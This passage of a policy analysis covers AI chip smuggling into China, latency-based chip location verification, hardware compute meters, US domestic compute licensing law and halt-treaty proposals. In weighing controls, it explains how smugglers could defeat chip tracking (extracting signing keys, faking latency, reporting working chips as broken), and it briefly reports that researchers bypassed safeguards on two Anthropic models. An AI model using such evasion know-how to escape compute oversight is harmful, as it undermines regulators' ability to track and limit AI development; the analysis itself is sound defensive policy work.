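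For a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, how much leakage matters depends on how much compute each country has. Epoch's central estimate is that smuggling increased the compute in China by about half. That is a serious loss, but the United States still had several times as much compute as China, and smuggled chips cost buyers more and came without support. Such a government can reasonably call the policy a partial success and try to reduce the leakage next year.

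A halt on superintelligence could fail because of a single forbidden training run. About 8,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed can reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a year. Those chips would draw about 10 megawatts and make up only 1.2 percent of the compute that Epoch thinks smugglers moved. Even if enforcement had stopped 98 percent of the smuggling, enough chips for such a run would still have reached China.

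The smuggled chips may not have ended up in one place. Many of the sellers that reporters found dealt in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, and a developer would have had to collect thousands and connect them. Only three of the twelve cases on Epoch's list involved 8,000 chips or more. For a halt, the size of the largest hidden cluster matters more than the total number of smuggled chips, and none of these estimates measures that size. How large a cluster would be dangerous depends on how much compute a given ability requires, and that amount is falling.

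Whether China joined a halt would matter even more. All of these estimates describe smuggling into a country whose laws let people sell the chips openly. If China joined and policed its own market, smugglers could no longer sell openly and would probably lose most of their customers. If it stayed out, smuggling would hardly matter, because Huawei's output in 2026 alone is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, more than a hundred times what that one training run would need.

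## Checking where a chip is after it is sold

An export license names a buyer and a destination, but an H100 doesn't transmit its location to BIS. After delivery, the bureau depends mostly on documents, which a smuggler can forge.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how hard it is to trace chips through paperwork. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users and others through server makers or a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. BIS can't easily examine a foreign reseller's books without help from that country's government. BIS's records show the total a buyer has received, but not how much it still has. An auditor could trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping manifests and warehouse logs, but a moderately resourced smuggler could defeat that check.

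### Timing the reply

A more promising method has the chip identify itself over the internet and measures how long the reply takes. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged this the best approach. It works in three steps:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and sends the result back.
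3. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and measures the total delay.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a chip licensed for Malaysia replies to a landmark in Singapore with a round trip of 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of cable away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fiber, at almost 300 km per millisecond, but even a direct radio link would raise the limit only to 1,500 km.

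The check can rule out locations but can't pinpoint the chip. Indirect cable routes, busy equipment and signing all add delay, so a chip 50 km away might also take 10 milliseconds to reply. A 40-millisecond reply would prove little, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow connection in Kuala Lumpur.

Officials can narrow the area by using several landmarks. Fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In *The Chip Security Act*, the think tank FAI, which supports mandatory checks, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles, enough to identify the country in nearly every case. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*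 (2026). Even at 20 miles, officials can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. They also can't learn who is using the chip, so the method does little to enforce the rule on renting to Chinese companies.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could obscure a chip's location by adding delay to its replies or by reducing delay with private high-speed cables. Adding delay doesn't help much against a distance limit, because a slow reply never proves that the chip is where it should be. Faster cables could fool a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not one that uses the physical limit on signal speed. Officials also have to protect the landmarks, since anyone who controls one can report false times.

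The method works only if the key never leaves the chip. Someone who extracted it could load it into a cheap device in Malaysia, which would answer every challenge on time while the chip was being used in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognizing each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

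A chip can reply only when it is running and connected to a network, so the method can't track it through shipping or storage. A smuggled chip would probably never reply. Officials would need a list of the chips that should reply, and a deadline for each, to notice a missing reply. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case had the right stickers, but they couldn't have signed a number. Company-1 could have claimed that the servers were still in their boxes, and BIS could then have asked to see a few running. CSET found response-time checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

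### What BIS could use within a year

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could start using in about a year. They rate the methods' effectiveness based on their own judgment rather than on tests.

| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspections | Established | High |
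| Fixed cameras in data centers | Relatively established | Medium |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High |
| Response-time checks | Novel | High |
| Deeper checks on a buyer's identity and owners | Established | Medium |
| Audits of those identity checks | Relatively established | Medium |
| Comparing a buyer's stated use with its business | Relatively established | Low |
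| Audits of compute supplied by cloud companies | Novel | Medium |

They recommend combining methods. Response-time checks would run all the time, video would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit when a shipment was risky or something looked wrong. Because BIS is short of staff, exporters and private auditors accredited by BIS would do much of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

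Under a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a buyer had diverted a tenth of its chips, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. Data centers already replace broken chips, so removing a few more would add little burden. But a flight from southern China to Bangkok takes only about three hours, so a well-organized smuggler might get a single chip back in time, though returning dozens at once would be much harder.

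The last method in the table would measure how much computing a customer had done:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 took to train. An auditor could check this figure against billing records and logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could split its work among several of them. Sharing information would also expose Chinese developers that stay under the November 2026 threshold by renting from several cloud companies.

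The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on visits to individual facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Checks on known data centers could similarly miss smuggled chips kept elsewhere.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers could use it to monitor their chips across data centers, and it could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Installation was optional, and smugglers would have good reason not to install it.

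On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of Epoch's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips. Nvidia gave no start date, list of covered models or consequence for refusing, according to Voltgrid News.

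Voltgrid News also reports that the signed identity checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, which would exclude the H100s and H200s already in use. However, researchers have demonstrated the basic method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia requires cloud companies in the region to join a monitoring program before they can become official partners. Because strict checks can reduce Nvidia's sales, BIS would need to see the results itself, including which chips had failed to respond. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

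### What hardware can do today

A regulator might want to check more than a chip's location. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by purpose. Monitoring detects what compute is doing, verification proves that a claim about it is true, and enforcement restricts or penalizes forbidden use.

Some monitoring is possible now. Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Power meters can reveal a large cluster, though they can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Software that combines power, network and chip data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

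A meter built into each chip would be much harder to avoid than a company's own logs. In one design, thousands of circuits would each track an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Another design would put a separate security processor in a tamper-proof case and route the chip's data through it. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the owner.

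No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meters would take four more years to become widespread enough. If the companies started now, they would reach that point between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari also ranks cryptographic proof of what a training run did and enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

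*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting how many chips an owner can connect, which is one of the more useful ideas for enforcing a halt on superintelligence. If chips worked together only in groups of up to 1,000, someone with 8,000 smuggled chips could still run many copies of a finished model but would struggle to train a very large one. The limit would not apply to chips already sold without it.

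### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require security mechanisms on exported chips in categories 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. In early December, it was one of three chip bills in the pending defense package.

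The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for a visit. This is a serious weakness because, if the department chose scheduled audits, exporters could comply with a method much like the one Company-1 allegedly passed by deception.

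The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend, though no one has publicly tested the software against determined smugglers.

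The direct cost also looks small. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Even the highest figure is about $2 for each AI chip that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Delays and paperwork may cost companies more. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a reseller with customers in Malaysia, who complained that the November export rules had added compliance work for honest buyers. He would gladly adopt the software if it helped them get approval.

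Security and trust are harder to settle. Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors", hidden ways into a chip, and "kill switches" that could disable it from afar. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and pointed to American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Supporters of the bill reply in *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* that its text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

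That answers the fear about what the bill would require, but the firmware is still a concern because any new code that handles keys and network messages could contain a flaw. Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence as open-source software, so customers can inspect it, but they still have to trust the chip underneath. A customer that doesn't want its chips online could ask for physical audits instead, if the Commerce Department allowed them.

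### The same tools under a domestic license

The Chip Security Act would apply to exported chips, but a smuggler who hides the export, as in the alleged Texas scheme, would not add a tracker. If chipmakers built tracking into every chip, officials could use it to detect such schemes and to check compliance with a domestic license to possess chips. Owners would register their chips, and a chip that stopped responding would prompt an inquiry.

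A domestic licensing office would need to know which building a chip was in, not just which country. Locating a chip to within 20 miles would not identify the building in northern Virginia, where many data centers stand close together. But domestic officials could get a warrant to inspect a site or subpoena its electricity bills without asking a foreign government.

To check compliance with a training license, officials could start with cloud companies' billing records if the chips were rented. If a company trained models on its own chips, there would be no billing records, so officials would have to rely on the company's internal logs, backed up by data on power use and inspections, until chips had built-in meters.

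Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, owners of six million chips would report 27,000 broken ones every year. Fewer than a third as many working chips, falsely reported as broken, would be enough for a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. A licensing office would therefore have to collect the chips reported as broken, or watch owners destroy them, as well as track the working ones.

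## What US law has required of compute owners at home

No federal office licenses or registers AI chips inside the United States. A company that installs 100,000 H100s in Texas may need zoning, power and air pollution permits, like the owner of any other large industrial site, but none of these depends on what the chips can do. Only one federal order has required owners to report large clusters. It did not require them to get permission, and it was in force for less than 15 months.

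### Where export law reaches inside the country

Export law applies inside the United States mainly through the deemed export rule, which covers showing controlled technology to foreign nationals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this idea broadly enough to take two AI models offline.

On June 12 the department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the same kind of letter it had sent Nvidia in 2022. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department had acted on a report that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic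 replied that the flaw was narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed were minor.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible but unsettled. Export law fits a model's weights best, because someone can copy them and carry them away. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mostly affect foreign employees, including researchers who might fix the flaw. The department could also try to control dangerous outputs, such as working attack code. The letter went further and treated any use of the running model as an export, despite BIS's long-standing advice that using software on someone else's server is not an export.

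The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's powers, but because of the withdrawal, a court may never decide the question.

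The episode is encouraging in one way for anyone who wants a halt, because officials stopped the use of a leading model within hours. But they did it by controlling foreigners' access, and the letter did not cover Anthropic's chips. The company could keep training new models with staff who were citizens or permanent residents. A developer that employed and served only such people would not have needed a license.

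### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. He based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defense. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023).

Companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models had to describe their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one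 data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second "for training AI".

The order did not specify how many bits those operations used, which made a large difference. At the H100's 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the threshold in H100s would be:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500

With 16-bit numbers, the answer doubles. It halves if the owner uses the higher speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

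| Chip and number format | Operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 50,500 |
| H100, 8-bit, counting skipped zeros | 3.96 × 10¹⁵ | 25,300 |
| B300, 4-bit | 15 × 10¹⁵ | 6,700 |

The owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that it had nothing to report, because developers mostly trained with 16-bit numbers at the time. As chips get faster at 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and developers learn to train with it, the same threshold covers ever smaller clusters. Export law mostly avoids this problem, because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length. A cluster threshold of 800 million TPP would have equaled about 50,500 H100s at either 8 or 16 bits. The AI Diffusion Rule later allowed a middle-group country almost exactly that amount for three years.

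The cluster threshold was also too high to cover every cluster that could complete a reportable training run. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. Much smaller clusters can reach that total in months, and 8,000 H100s could do so in a year at realistic speeds. Their owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster, so if the developer did not report the run, the government's list of clusters would not have helped anyone find it.

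### Quarterly reports to BIS

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a one-time mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email BIS every quarter if they planned a reportable training run or cluster in the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the companies would have 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter.

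The proposal fixed some of the order's problems. BIS specified that owners should ignore speed gained by skipping zeros, which rules out the third row of the table, but it still didn't name a bit length. It dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so an owner could no longer be sure of avoiding a report by spreading linked machines across two buildings. It also raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits a second.

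The burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year answering. A domestic license with similar thresholds would start with similarly few applicants, which would be far easier to manage than the export applications BIS handles each year.

But BIS could not have refused permission for a training run. If a company had written on April 15 that it would start a run in June, BIS could have asked how it would protect the weights and what tests it planned. It could not have delayed the run, even if the answers were alarming. The penalty for withholding answers was also weak. Under the Defense Production Act, a willful failure to report carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and only the prison term would worry anyone at a large AI company.

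BIS's legal case for the reports was far removed from licensing. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information to assess whether industry can supply the military, so BIS argued that the armed forces would need advanced models and that officials had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable. The government might also use the reports to decide whether it should "stimulate development".

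### Revocation and a voluntary replacement

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He later called his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *ENSURING A NATIONAL POLICY FRAMEWORK FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025). The BIS proposal was meant to carry out the order, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as unfinished two months before the revocation. The power to collect the information comes from the Defense Production Act and an older delegation to the Commerce Department, so a later president could probably bring back the reports without Congress.

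Nothing replaced the cluster reports. Trump addressed models in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary program in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, so training compute no longer matters. The order states that its section on models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

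The new executive order requires less of compute owners than the Biden order did, since the owner of a large cluster has no duty to tell anyone about it. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls the new order the federal government's most far-reaching step into the AI market, because the Biden order never encouraged developers to hand over the models themselves. That may be right for models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary program leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

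### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed going further, though none of their bills would create a general license to own compute.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who or what it covers | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal evaluation before deployment | Developers of advanced AI | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No construction or upgrades until Congress passes new AI laws | AI data centers | Announced March 2026 |
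| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow or shut down a model, on government order in some emergencies | Models that cost $100 million or more to train | Sponsor seeking passage by the end of 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Any person or company | Unveiled September 2026 |

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, comes closest to a cap on compute. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts can power at most 16,000 of the chips. The bill counts connected sites under common ownership as one data center, so a company could not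 avoid the moratorium by dividing a large site into small ones.

Under the bill, existing data centers could keep running, and their owners could train any model on the chips they already had. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Its quarterly reports would have to cover water, energy, noise and jobs at each data center, but not the number of chips. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, which would link the domestic and foreign rules more closely than any BIS rule has.

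Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran are sponsors of the Kill Switch Act. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and that fines would reach $20 million a day. The bill's $100 million threshold is currently in the same range as the old compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million on H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 40 percent of their top speed. Cheaper chips would bring that cost below $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover the same run.

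Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the bill closest to a halt. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before public release. Sanders' summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The best models of late 2026 arguably already meet that description, so the new department would have to decide very early what the ban meant. People who broke it could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

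None of these bills looks close to passing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections. The Kill Switch Act perhaps has the best chance. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants a vote before the new Congress begins, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

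### Could officials use an existing law?

A president who wanted domestic licenses quickly might try to create them without going through Congress. The export statute is a poor fit for this because it focuses on foreign transactions and threats.

The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information, allocate scarce materials among buyers for national defense, and forbid people to hoard them. These powers exist to get goods to the military and its suppliers. A lawyer could argue that advanced chips are scarce and critical, and that the government may therefore decide who gets them. But using the powers to keep chips idle, or to stop a company from training a model on chips it already owns, would nearly reverse their purpose.

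Courts would probably be skeptical of a licensing office that Congress had not authorized. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In 2022 it held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. Whether to let some of the world's most valuable companies train their next models is surely such a question. Passing a new statute would take longer, but without one the office might lose its first serious lawsuit.

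Congress would also have to choose an agency. BIS knows the chips and has run one survey of developers, but it already struggles to check exports. The Energy Department has experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets. A new department would have a clearer purpose but need years to hire people.

### Refusals, property and speech

An exporter that BIS turns down has few remedies, because the 2018 act exempts licensing decisions from most ordinary court review. Judges have traditionally accepted this limit for foreign trade, but they would be less likely to accept it for a company that wants to use its own property at home. Under the Constitution, the government generally has to give such a company notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond. In an emergency, it can act first if a prompt hearing follows.

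A domestic law would need to avoid the flaws of the letter to Anthropic, which took effect immediately and set no public standard. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should write meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly asked for the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

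Owners would also claim that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation. The claim would be strong if officials confiscated chips, because the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about raisins that the government must pay when it takes personal property. The claim would be much weaker against a rule that only limited how owners used their chips. Courts weigh such a rule's economic effect against its public purpose, and a cluster barred from training a very large model could still run existing models or simulate the weather. A company that had just spent $50 billion on a data center for training would have some argument for compensation, which is one reason to set limits before companies build.

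The free-speech objection to licensing compute depends on what the license covers. In a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is much less clear whether that protection extends to model weights, which are numbers that no person wrote. Courts distrust any system that requires official permission to speak, and they insist on short deadlines and quick review by a judge. A license based on the number of chips or operations would be easier to defend than one based on what a model can say, because it would treat all content alike. A ban on publishing weights would be the hardest to defend.

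### The nuclear precedent

The United States already has a licensing system for nuclear materials and reactors that covers nearly every activity a compute license might. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may acquire, possess, use or transfer plutonium or enriched uranium without government authorization, now usually a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Building and operating a reactor requires further permission. The NRC also licenses exports of the same materials, so one agency covers both domestic transactions and exports.

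The law's stated purposes include protecting public health and safety as well as national security, so the commission can refuse a license because of the risk of an accident at home. People whose interests a decision affects can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court.

The NRC also has a way to add up different materials, much as TPP does for chips. Its strictest security rules apply to highly enriched uranium, uranium-233 and plutonium in any combination for which:

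grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

Someone with 2,000 grams of uranium-235 and 1,200 grams of plutonium is exactly at the threshold, because 2,000 + 2.5 × 1,200 = 5,000. The sum covers everything at a site, so dividing the material into smaller containers does not lower it. Smaller amounts carry lighter duties, and some small sealed sources need no individual application.

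Nuclear license holders measure their stocks at regular intervals and have to explain any shortage. The sender and the receiver both report each transfer, which gives the government two records to compare. BIS has nothing like this for chips. Nuclear accounting is not perfect, though. In the mid-1960s, auditors found about 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Investigators never settled whether someone had stolen it or whether residue in pipes, waste and measurement errors explained the shortage.

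Belfield borrows another part of nuclear regulation, the "safety case", in which an operator must show with evidence that a plant will be acceptably safe. He suggests that AI developers first notify the government of very large training runs, later submit a safety case for each, and eventually need approval. Safety cases would be harder to make for AI than for reactors, because engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior before building it, but developers often can't do the same for a model. Review times would also be a problem, because reactor reviews have often taken years and a leading developer may start a new frontier model once or twice a year.

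Chips are more widespread than plutonium, with millions owned by companies, and most of their uses are harmless. They also emit no radiation for an inspector to detect. A chip license would cover universities, hospitals and film studios unless it exempted small owners.

The order of government control and private ownership may matter most. In 1946 Congress made the government the owner of the country's fissionable material. It let companies hold the material under license in 1954 and own it from 1964. Each of these later steps gave companies new rights, so there were few existing owners to compensate or to lobby against the rules. Companies already own AI chips, so a domestic licensing law would restrict existing owners.

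## What halt plans would license at home

Several groups that want to halt the development of superintelligence have written plans to control the chips that companies already own. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that a halt works only if it covers every country. They concede that the political will for a halt does not exist yet, and they call their numbers best guesses.

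A treaty binds governments, so the United States would need a domestic law to carry it out. The draft treaty rarely mentions licenses, but it describes much of what an American licensing office would have to do.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft covers any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s:

16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if they work together on a job. A cluster is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit matters for chips like the H20, which has modest processing power but a lot of memory. An owner could have 106 H20s without exceeding the TPP limit, but 14 of them, at 96 gigabytes each, exceed the memory limit.

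Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every covered cluster and gather the chips into declared sites. Companies would still own their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras, while owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. Governments would keep a register of locations and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body, even within one country. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

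The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in the draft's appendix, where Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take about two years. Most of the world's AI compute is in large data centers, so the early steps would cover most of it. To find small clusters, officials would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, offers to buy chips, tips from whistleblowers and police stings.

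The draft regulates each training run by the total number of operations it uses:

- Up to 10²², a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
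- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10²³ is illegal.

American or Chinese inspectors could block a training run in either country, so a Chinese official could stop one in Texas. Congress would probably find this very hard to accept, but without something like it, each government would have to take the other's word for what its companies were training.

The draft would ban training runs that use more than about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, so companies could not train new models even on the scale of 2023. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because better methods keep making models trained with the same amount of compute more capable. Chip owners could still run existing models as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were not training new ones. Otherwise, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

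Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales between member countries would have a presumption of approval, and sales to any other country would face a presumption of denial. If China signed, it would get easier treatment than under current US export law, while a US ally that refused to sign would lose access.

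### Other plans

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that governments could use to stop large training runs. The paper doesn't set its own thresholds, but it cites examples from other proposals: 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. The plan combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and customers, and legal controls such as licenses and production quotas.

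They compare the system to income tax. A tax law defines what people owe, employers withhold the money from wages, and auditors check afterward. In the same way, a government would set a compute limit, chips would refuse to exceed it, and inspectors would review logs and supply chains. They acknowledge that the built-in limits need more development.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes a metered license, under which a chip would receive permission for a set amount of training or use and then need new permission to continue. If each allowance were small, a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next allowance, which officials can't do with an export license.

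AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes and recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries move almost all their chips to licensed data centers that both may inspect. AI still improves, but under a shared limit that rises gradually.

Plan A aims for enough inspection that the United States could be confident about at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. Epoch's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 30,000. If all of these ran in one place at the speed MIRI assumes, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. Plan A could tolerate a hidden project of this size better than a complete halt could, because legal developers would have far more compute.

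### The thresholds in one unit

Converting the cluster thresholds to H100-equivalents shows how much lower MIRI's is than the others.

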